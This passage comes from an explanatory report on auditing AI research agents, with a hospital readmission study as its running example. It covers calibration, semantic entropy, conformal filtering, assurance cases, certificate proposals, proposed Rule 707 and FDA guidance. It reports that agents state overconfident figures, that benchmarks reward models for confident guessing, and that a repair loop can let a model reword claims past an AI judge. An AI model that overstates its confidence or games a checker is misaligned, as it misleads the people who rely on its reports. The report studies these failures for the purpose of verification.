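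Evidence about agents therefore comes mostly from tasks with a checkable outcome. *DualStake* (2026) reports that deep research agents are usually overconfident unless developers train them for calibration. It also found that an agent's stated confidence was better calibrated when requested after each search than when requested after the final answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of eliciting confidence, and the stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate with all three. It suggests this happens because an agent that has committed to an action is inclined to justify it. That would also explain why asking after each search worked better in *DualStake*, though neither experiment isolates the cause.

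Both results suggest that the managers can use the agent's confidence to decide which claims to check first, but should not assume that claims given 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. A vendor can correct the figures by comparing them with outcomes on similar work. In the example above, the vendor would replace 90% with 80%, and 60% with 40%.

### Semantic entropy

Instead of asking a model how sure it is, a tester can measure how much its answers vary. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the variation, because "readmissions fell by 12%" and "there was a 12% drop in readmissions" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy gets round this by grouping answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the steps:

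1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Use a second model to test which answers imply each other, and put those answers in the same group.
3. Calculate −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning would give 0.

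Ten identical wrong answers also give 0, so a low score indicates consistency but not necessarily correctness. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases in which a model repeated the same answer every time were wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that semantic entropy could detect confabulations, a subset of false answers that are arbitrary and tend to change from one attempt to the next. If the hospital's agent counts planned returns as readmissions in every run, it will get 0.88 every time, and the entropy will be 0.

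The method also needs adapting for long texts, since two reports of 100 claims will almost never mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies it to one claim at a time. The researchers generate 25 other responses to the same prompt, sort them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculate the entropy across the three groups. But the entropy is 0 if all 25 responses contradict the claim, and also if none of them mentions it, so an auditor would need to see which group the responses fall into as well as the score. For a research agent, generating the 25 responses also requires running the full research task 25 times.

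### Conformal filtering

Conformal methods delete doubtful claims and give a guarantee about those that remain. Mohri and Hashimoto developed a version for factual claims in 2024, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets out its formulas. The method needs a score for each claim, such as the model's stated confidence, and past reports in which people have labelled every claim true or false.

For each labelled report, the method finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. Suppose one report has five claims:

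| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | True | True | False | True | True |

The threshold has to be just above 0.80, which removes the false claim and also the two true ones below it. The method then sorts the thresholds of all n labelled reports from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate that the user will accept. With 99 reports and α = 0.1, this is the 90th threshold. If it is 0.92, the system deletes every claim in a new report that scores below 0.92.

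The method guarantees that all the remaining claims are true with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%. Like the 99 labelled reports, the new report has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new report comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest labelled threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

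This argument holds even if the scores are poor. If they are nearly random, the threshold will be so high that little text survives, and even an empty report satisfies the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness and still keep most of the original text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), however, argues that filtering often leaves responses incomplete or unhelpful, and that a language model asked to repair the gaps may add new false claims.

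Long reports are likely to lose more, because a single false claim breaks the guarantee. If claims were independent, each claim in a 20-claim report would need a 99.5% chance of being true for there to be a 90% chance that all of them are. In a report of 142 statements, the average length for GPT-5's deep research mode in DeepTRACE, each would need a 99.93% chance.

The guarantee is also an average over reports. Suppose 80% of a vendor's reports are on easy topics, where the filter succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 20% are on hard ones, where it succeeds 60% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but the hospital's report might be on a hard topic. Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

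### When conditions change

The labelled data and the new data must be exchangeable, which means that every order of the reports is equally probable. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists ordinary events that can break this condition, such as rephrasing the question, changing the model that writes the answer, or changing the program that splits the answer into claims.

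The guarantee from conformal prediction can fail even when the model and the kind of task stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets while varying the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the quantisation, the number format of the weights. Tests run at the same settings as calibration substantially overstated the method's reliability under other settings. Larger models may be less sensitive, but they also lose the guarantee if the settings change the distribution of scores.

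A vendor's 90% guarantee to the hospital therefore applies only to the configuration the vendor calibrated. A provider that switches to a lower-precision number format at busy times could invalidate the guarantee without telling anyone. The proofs of which model ran would help, because the vendor could tie the calibration to a particular version of the weights.

### How errors accumulate

A report can be unreliable even if each of its claims is very likely to be true. Suppose it has 20 claims, each 97% reliable. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is

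0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

Errors in one report are rarely independent, since one misread field in the patient records could make several claims false at once. But the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, 20 × 0.03 = 0.60, so the chance that all 20 claims are true is at least 40%, however the errors are related. If the errors always occur together, that chance is 97%. The expected number of false claims is 0.6 in every case.

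Slight overconfidence about each claim also compounds across a report. An agent that rates each claim as 99% reliable will estimate an 82% chance that the report has no errors, when the true chance is 54%.

The damage a false claim does depends on where it comes in the derivation. A mistaken remark about another hospital's programme does not change the 0.88 figure, but a wrong definition of readmission affects every later step. Researchers have tried to account for this when measuring an agent's uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes UProp, a framework that divides the uncertainty at each step into what arises at that step and what is inherited from earlier ones. For the hospital's agent, the regression step might add little uncertainty of its own but inherit a lot from the choice of patients.

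Another framework, SAUP, weights each step by its situation and combines the steps with a root mean square:

U = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wₙ × Uₙ)² )

Here Uₙ is the uncertainty at step n, Wₙ is its weight, and N is the number of steps. Squaring gives more influence to a single very uncertain step. With equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.46, while their ordinary average is 0.3. The result ranks runs by how doubtful they are, but it isn't the probability of an error.

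It is unclear whether the weights help. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested several weightings inspired by SAUP, including a learned one, which beat equal weights in 7 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give. The researchers had to adapt SAUP to the records they had, so they don't count this result as evidence against the original method.

Using several agents doesn't necessarily reduce uncertainty either, since they may agree only because they share the same errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this false consensus as a separate source of uncertainty.

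### Why models guess

Models may give confident wrong answers partly because developers reward them for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Because developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, they end up favouring models that guess.

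Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from their figures, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

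o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, but it would have scored slightly better if it had answered no questions.

The proposed remedy is to give partial credit t for abstaining and to state this rule in the question. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. With 75% credit for abstaining, for example, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of

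L = t / (1 − t)

points for each wrong answer, here 3 points. Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric". They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers pay much less attention to separate tests for false answers.

They then tested whether this would change a developer's decision about a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped the three other frontier models they tested. Without it, all four scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so the models were still answering too often.

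### Whether models follow the rule

Stating an abstention threshold works only if the model can apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with their answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

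They also barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole problem. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test generally did abstain more as the threshold rose. Small models may be worse at this, but the result is a good reason to test several thresholds before concluding that a model follows them.

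Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. It estimates the probability that each answer is right and withholds any answer whose estimate is below the threshold, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. This method also depends on its calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

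### Adoption by benchmarks

Of ten of the best-known evaluations that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in June 2025, only WildBench gave any credit for abstaining, and its grading guide might still rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't consider this enough, since a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

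A prominent ranking has since given a small weight to penalties for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and refusing to answer carries no penalty, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it. But in version 4.3 of the company's overall Intelligence Index, from September 2026, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding false answers for 5%. Sebastian Raschka reports the same weights for version 5.0. A developer who wants a higher ranking therefore still has more to gain from improving accuracy than from avoiding false answers.

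### Doubts that the numbers leave out

The 99.7% probability that the programme helped covers only chance variation in the records. It leaves out the spread across defensible analyses and assumes that no unrecorded difference between the two groups explains the result. Suppose the managers think there is a 60% chance that the groups were comparable. If they were not, the data are no guide, and the managers would put the programme's chance of having helped at 50%. The overall probability is then

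0.6 × 0.997 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.80

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 60%, which is a judgement by people who know the hospital. None of the methods above can supply it. Reporting the two figures separately would make the judgement visible. US intelligence analysts similarly have to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence.

These measures can also miss reasons to doubt a report's sources. A report that cites only the favourable trials may contain no false claim for a conformal filter to remove. The filter might even make a report more misleading. If a warning that the records omit returns to other hospitals had a low score, the filter would delete it but keep the 0.88 figure.

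The study of open mathematical problems shows that a probability can also depend on the question. Five of the 100 problems on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's list of open problems already had published solutions. Two others omitted a condition, and the model correctly answered the question as written without solving the problem mathematicians had in mind. Khaitan and colleagues could exclude these cases because their team included specialists who knew what the questions were supposed to mean.

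The hospital's managers asked whether the programme lowered readmissions within 30 days. They could get a perfectly calibrated answer and still not know whether two more nurses would help patients more than the programme does.

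## Joining the separate checks into one record

By now, the hospital's managers could have a signed log, a rerun of the script, verdicts on the citations, a grid of alternative estimates and a confidence interval. They would still need an argument connecting these results to the conclusion that the programme lowered readmissions. Safety engineers write such arguments in a form called an assurance case.

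### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case begins with a top claim, such as "this infusion pump is acceptably safe". An argument divides that claim into sub-claims, for example that the pump delivers the right dose and that its alarm works, and divides those further until each rests on evidence such as a test report. Each step also depends on conditions. For example, a test of the alarm counts only if the tested pump ran the same software as the pumps on sale.

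*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) contrasts assurance cases with assurance based on standards, which essentially specify only the evidence to produce. A standard might require the hospital to keep a log and rerun the script. An assurance case would also have to explain why this evidence shows that the programme worked, and trying to write that explanation would reveal that the evidence is insufficient.

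Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These disasters were followed by recommendations that operators be required to argue explicitly that their systems were safe. *Safety Cases* traces the modern concepts to work in the 1990s at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, which drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue.

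*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a stricter version of the method, tries to counter confirmation bias by having engineers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they answered each one. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, as other hospitals' records would if they showed that the programme's patients went there instead. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence for a claim without suggesting that the claim is false. For example, if nurses mostly offered the programme to healthier patients, the 0.88 would no longer be good evidence that the programme helped.

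*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that monitoring would detect every novel cyberattack within a day, and finds that practitioners still have to set the thresholds for acceptable doubt themselves.

A manufacturer can spend months on an assurance case because it covers every pump of the same design. But a research agent writes a new report in minutes, and each conclusion needs its own argument, so three recent proposals automate much of the work of building these arguments.

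### Argument graphs

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, has a language model draft the argument and an ordinary program decide whether to accept it. The draft is a graph with six types of node: claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences (which connect sub-claims to higher claims) and uncertainties. The program accepts the graph only if it passes five tests:

1. Every claim links to at least one piece of evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
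2. All evidence comes from an authorised type of source.
3. Every sub-claim that the rules require is present.
4. No two claims conflict directly, unless the graph represents the conflict openly.
5. Every node written by AI links to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits, in W3C's PROV format.

If the graph fails, the program lists the violations, and the model or a person revises the draft.

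The third test could help the hospital most. Someone could write a rule that any claim about a programme's effect needs a sub-claim that the two groups of patients were comparable. The agent would then have to state that premise. If it had no evidence for the premise, it would have to label it an assumption, and a person would have to approve it.

The first test checks only that a claim is linked to evidence, not that the evidence supports it. If the agent claimed that discharge programmes lower readmissions and linked the claim to the READI trial, in which readmissions rose, the graph could pass all five tests. Adding an AI judge to check whether the evidence supports the claim would help, but the repair loop would give the model several chances to get past it. If the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that at least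 one of five rewordings passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

People have to write the rules, choose the authorised sources and approve the assumptions. Moghaddam acknowledges that the tests don't show that the rules are fair or correct. The proposal consists of a design and worked examples, with no measurements of how the system performs.

### The Universal Assurance Card

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes a card that would accompany each answer in high-stakes uses. It has about 30 fields, which cover matters such as the stability of the answer when someone rewords the question, the share of claims with support, calibration, the age of the sources, the model version and any steps that nobody verified. It also carries one of four verdicts:

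- *Certified* means that every required check passed.
- *Partial* means that some less important steps remain unverified, and the card names them.
- *Residue* means that the system removed some claims and kept the largest set that passed.
- *Abstain* means that the system gives no answer, and the card lists the reasons.

Separate certificates written in Lean supply the values. For the evidence fields, one language model splits the answer into claims and another scores how strongly the sources support and contradict each claim. Lean then checks the arithmetic, including the rule that blocks an answer if too many of its claims have contradicting evidence, but it cannot check whether those scores are correct. Koomullil lists five such judgements that no proof can replace and that need regular testing against human labels or other outside evidence.

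In an example with invented numbers, a system recommends the blood thinner apixaban for a patient with poor kidney function. One of its 12 claims is that the patient's kidney function falls within the drug's approved range, but the label contradicts this. The contradicted claim carries 8% of the weight, above the 5% limit, so the system removes it and issues a *residue* card with a coverage of 0.92. A sample policy for clinical use requires 95% support, so a clinician would have to approve what remains.

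The card's own consistency rule is deliberately light. As published, it requires a *certified* card to have no unverified steps, no contradicted claims and passing safety checks, but it doesn't require any share of the claims to be supported. A card could therefore be *certified* even if the sources neither support nor contradict any of its claims. The separate policy is meant to catch this, so a reader who sees only the verdict could be badly misled.

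The 22 types of certificate beneath the card compile in Lean, but the card exists only as a specification, and nobody has yet tested its verdicts against those of experts. Koomullil did test the evidence certificate on 264 answers with a planted contradiction and 203 unaltered ones. When the system required support for at least half of an answer by weight, it blocked all the answers with planted contradictions and 6.4% of the unaltered ones. When it required 95%, the level in the sample clinical policy, it blocked 22.7% of the unaltered answers. A simpler check for contradictions alone caught 97.7% of the planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered answers, so the certificate added little in this test.

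The perfect detection rate is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5 both scored the claims and was one of three models that helped select which planted contradictions were clear enough to include. The three models were unanimous on about 94% of them, so GPT-5 had already identified nearly all the contradictions in the test. Another certificate, which checks an agent's actions before they happen, blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions in a test. That was well short of its 95% target, but more than the 5 blocked by a list of forbidden commands.

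The card would also fit the hospital's report poorly. It has no field for the assumptions behind an estimate or for how the estimate varies across defensible analyses, so both could appear only as unverified steps.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account

A card or graph can still rest on a model's judgements. Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, presented at a workshop in December 2025, describes TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), under which an answer should come with evidence that someone can check without trusting the model or its explanation. A TAIR record has fields for the question, the answer and the evidence. The evidence should be much easier to check than to produce, and its form depends on the subject and the user.

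One of their examples is whether 474,397,531 is prime. Call the number N. The model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) supplied a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 and a number a such that

a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N

a^((N−1)/p) does not, for each prime factor p of N − 1

Here N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, so there are four values of p to test. The same method works by hand for 7. With a = 3, dividing 3⁶ by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 3³ and 3² leaves 6 and 2, so 7 is prime. The reader doesn't need to know how the model found a. The model then wrote a Lean version so that the reader doesn't have to trust the underlying theorem either.

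The legal example shows how much weaker the checks become outside mathematics. The question was whether a disability campaigner could sue a hotel she never intended to visit. The model extracted 40 arguments from four briefs, with 52 attacks and 40 relations of support between them. It also wrote a program to check the result. The program tests whether every link leads to an existing argument, but it prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing any dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to decide whether the program can be trusted.

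The model also rated the case as close because 19 arguments favoured one side and 21 the other. The researchers included only some of the briefs filed, and adding another could have reversed the balance without changing the law.

In the full design, language models would propose types of evidence, produce the evidence, score it and look for gaps. The user would accept or reject the result. Experts would still have to judge whether an argument was legally accurate. Bowers and Ludäscher carried out the two example dialogues but had not yet built the system.

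### A joined record for the hospital

Suppose a second script, written from the study plan, also gave 0.88, and the hospital entered everything it knew into one record. The top claim in the record is that the programme cut 30-day readmissions by 12%.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The named model wrote the report | Vendor's signed receipt | Partly established |
| The vendor didn't discard other runs | Vendor's word | Unchecked |
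| The script gives 0.88 on the hospital's extract | Rerun on a clean computer | Established |
| The script follows the study plan | Second script gives 0.88, and a records specialist approved the definitions | Established |
| The extract contains every readmission | Nobody has asked other hospitals for their records | Unchecked |
| The papers support the claims that cite them | AI judge's verdicts, 20 of which a person checked | Partly established |
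| The 14 papers are a fair selection | None | Unchecked |
| The result holds in other defensible analyses | Ratios of 0.88, 0.89, 0.96 and 1.02 | Partly established |
| No unrecorded difference between the groups explains the result | E-value of 1.53, which doesn't show whether such a difference exists | Unchecked |
| Claims that the agent makes with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten | No record of its past accuracy | Unchecked |

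Some rows matter much more than others, so counting them would be a poor way to judge the conclusion. The top claim needs a complete extract, comparable groups, and a result that holds in other defensible analyses, and the hospital has established none of these. The two rows about the papers do not affect the 0.88, and the model's identity matters little to it because an analyst has rerun the script.

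The record does support the narrower claim that patients in the programme had a 12% lower rate of recorded readmissions than the comparison patients in the extract. This is the same idea as the card's *residue* verdict. But the narrower claim doesn't show whether paying for another year will prevent readmissions, which is what the managers want to know. They would learn more by requesting data from neighbouring hospitals than by checking the remaining citations.

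### Different units and different conditions

The hospital's record was easy to fill in because a person decided what each result meant for each sub-claim. Automating that judgment would be much harder. The three proposals cover this problem only briefly, so the analysis below is an inference from how the individual tools work, except where a source is cited.

| Check | What it covers | Main condition |
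|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | Tokens or a whole reply | The provider ran the committed model in the form that the proof requires |
| Citation check | One claim and its source | The judge understood both |
| Lean proof | One formal theorem | The formal statement matches the written one |
| Rerun | The numbers from one script | The data and software are the same |
| Multiverse analysis | A set of estimates | The list of options is complete and valid |
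| Conformal filter | All remaining claims in a report | The report comes from the same source as the labelled ones |

A joined record has to connect the sentence "readmissions fell by 12%" to, say, its eight tokens, the one number from a script that it depends on, and the set of 100 claims it belongs to. Even then, the results don't combine into a single probability, because the chance that all the sub-claims are true depends on how often their errors coincide. Koomullil states the general rule that the joint probability can't be calculated from the separate probabilities alone. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accordingly requires anyone who combines confidence levels to add a claim justifying the method.

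The conditions can also conflict. A vendor might calibrate a conformal filter on its usual floating-point model, then switch to an integer version so that it can prove which model ran. The proof would be valid, but the filter's 90% guarantee would apply only to the floating-point version. To have both, the vendor would need to label a new set of reports from the integer version and recalibrate the filter on them.

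The order of the checks matters too. Suppose an argument graph passes all of Moghaddam's tests, and then a conformal filter deletes the low-scoring claim that the two groups were comparable. Every remaining claim still has its evidence, but the argument has lost a step it needs. The system would have to test the graph again after filtering.

### When someone edits the text

A check applies to the text as it stood when it was checked. If a judge confirms that a source supports "the programme was associated with fewer readmissions" and an editor shortens this to "the programme cut readmissions", the old verdict is now attached to a causal claim that nobody has checked. Storing a hash of the sentence with the verdict would reveal the edit, but even adding a comma changes the hash, so someone would have to repeat the check after every edit or decide which edits matter.

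Hashing each sentence separately also misses edits elsewhere that change what the sentence means. If an editor deletes the word "unplanned" from the definition of a readmission on page 2, every later sentence about readmissions changes meaning, but its hash stays the same. To catch this, the record would have to list the definitions each claim depends on.

Koomullil's audit procedure includes comparing the answer with the text stored in the certificate, which would expose edits made after the checks. But the system can also add new text while producing the answer. In the apixaban example, it removes the contradicted claim and then advises a lower dose or a different drug. The example doesn't show that this advice was among the 11 claims that passed, so the card's 0.92 may not cover the sentence a doctor would act on.

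## Where courts and regulators already ask for a reviewable basis

Nobody requires the hospital to keep a joined record for its report, but people who offer a conclusion in courtrooms, banks and intelligence agencies have long had to show what it rests on. Regulators are now working out how far that duty extends to AI systems. One of the most detailed public debates is about Rule 707, a proposed US federal rule of evidence.

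### Evidence without an expert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to convince the judge that it is more likely than not reliable before the jury hears it. If the expert used an AI system, the judge examines that too. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

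Suppose an outside company runs the hospital's discharge programme and sues for a bonus due if readmissions fall by at least 10%. The company offers the agent's report as evidence through the manager who typed the request. The hospital's lawyers can question the manager about the request but not about the regression, and they can't cross-examine the agent. Rule 902(13) would let the company authenticate the report with a written certificate about the process that produced it. Like a signed log, the certificate would establish where the report came from but not whether it was reliable.

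The committee's first draft of Rule 707, from August 2025, dealt with "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. If the same statement would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. In the invented lawsuit, the judge might ask these questions:

| The evidence must | Question about the 0.88 |
|---|---|
| Help the judge or jury decide the case | Does the ratio bear on whether the company earned its bonus? |
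| Rest on sufficient facts or data | Does the extract include readmissions to other hospitals? |
| Come from reliable principles and methods | How often is the agent right on similar studies? |
| Reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case | Did the code count only unplanned returns, as the study plan required? |

The committee decided against adding these cases to Rule 702 itself because it had amended that rule in 2023 and because a clause about machines would be too specific for a general rule.

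### Comments for and against

The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a comment from the Washington Legal Foundation, points out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried that judges would apply the stricter test to location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others said the cost of hiring technical experts would favour rich litigants.

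Some critics feared that proposed Rule 707 would make it easier to use AI output without an expert. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, not less. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing about the law, since a judge can already admit such output through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. But a rule that explains how to admit this evidence might still encourage more lawyers to try it.

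The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should therefore meet the same standards.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice told the committee that AI evidence without an expert had not appeared in court, and that judges could already require experts under their general power to manage trials. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that software that only copies the contents of a phone may not need an expert, but that an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people does an expert's work. A survey of federal judges asked about deepfakes, meaning fabricated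 evidence that someone passes off as genuine, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a challenge of that kind.

### The redraft of May 2026

After reading the comments, the committee considered three new versions. The first would always require an expert to convince the judge that the output is reliable. The third would also require an expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the second, which creates a presumption that the party offering the evidence must provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

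The redraft also writes out the four requirements instead of referring to Rule 702, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It drops the exception for simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, and adds one for facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

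Some commenters wanted separate standards for AI instead of requirements borrowed from the rule on human experts. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, objected that an expert who relied on AI would then have to satisfy two sets of standards.

The explanatory note that accompanies the redraft comes close to a list of audit questions. It expects judges to consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the people in the case;
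- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the system works.

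If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. A good track record could then replace an explanation of the derivation, although it has the same weakness as a benchmark score. The judge should not be able to stop there, because the fourth requirement concerns the application of the method to the facts of the case.

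In the company's lawsuit, an expert could avoid much of this difficulty by rerunning the agent's script and defending the 0.88 as an ordinary statistical result. The expert could not do this if the agent had only read some documents and judged that the programme had worked.

### No rule yet

On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to publish the redraft for another round of comments. Members wanted technical experts and practising lawyers to examine it first and advise on whether courts needed a rule at all. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was by then more than three years from taking effect.

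The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. This is hard under the redraft's definition because a spreadsheet that predicts next month's admissions from last year's also makes predictions for an objective that a person has set, yet few people would call it artificial intelligence.

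The meeting did not resolve the matter, and Rule 707 remains a draft with no legal force. On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Under existing rules, courts can ask how an expert used AI. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over an expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that parties must disclose the "facts or data considered" by an expert, which can include prompts, uploaded files and the AI system's replies. Draft reports are usually protected from disclosure, but that protection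 may not apply if the AI supplied the analysis and the expert merely adopted it.

In a Texas case about a factory explosion, an engineer working for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later returned a $61.5 million verdict and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, though it is impossible to tell how much the chat history contributed. The request resembles the instructions that Bertran and colleagues gave their most biased agents, and someone who read only the finished report could easily have missed it.

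Ontario may go further and require disclosure of AI systems, training methods and prompts in civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes the proposed rules, which were awaiting approval from the province's attorney general in November 2026.

### Medicine

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. Software that fails this condition can still be sold, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a device.

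The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, underlying logic and data, and clinical validation results. The software should also alert the clinician to relevant gaps in a patient's data.

This leaves the checking to a clinician who may have only a few minutes. A general description of the logic also doesn't show how a language model reached a particular recommendation. The clinician could check a cited guideline but might not notice that the model had ignored another.

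For drugs, the FDA itself reviews the evidence. In January 2025, it published a draft framework for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the AI model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this role.
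5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the role.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can therefore go home after taking the drug. If this prediction is the only basis for the decision, the model's influence is high and an error would be serious, so the company would need strong evidence that the model is credible.

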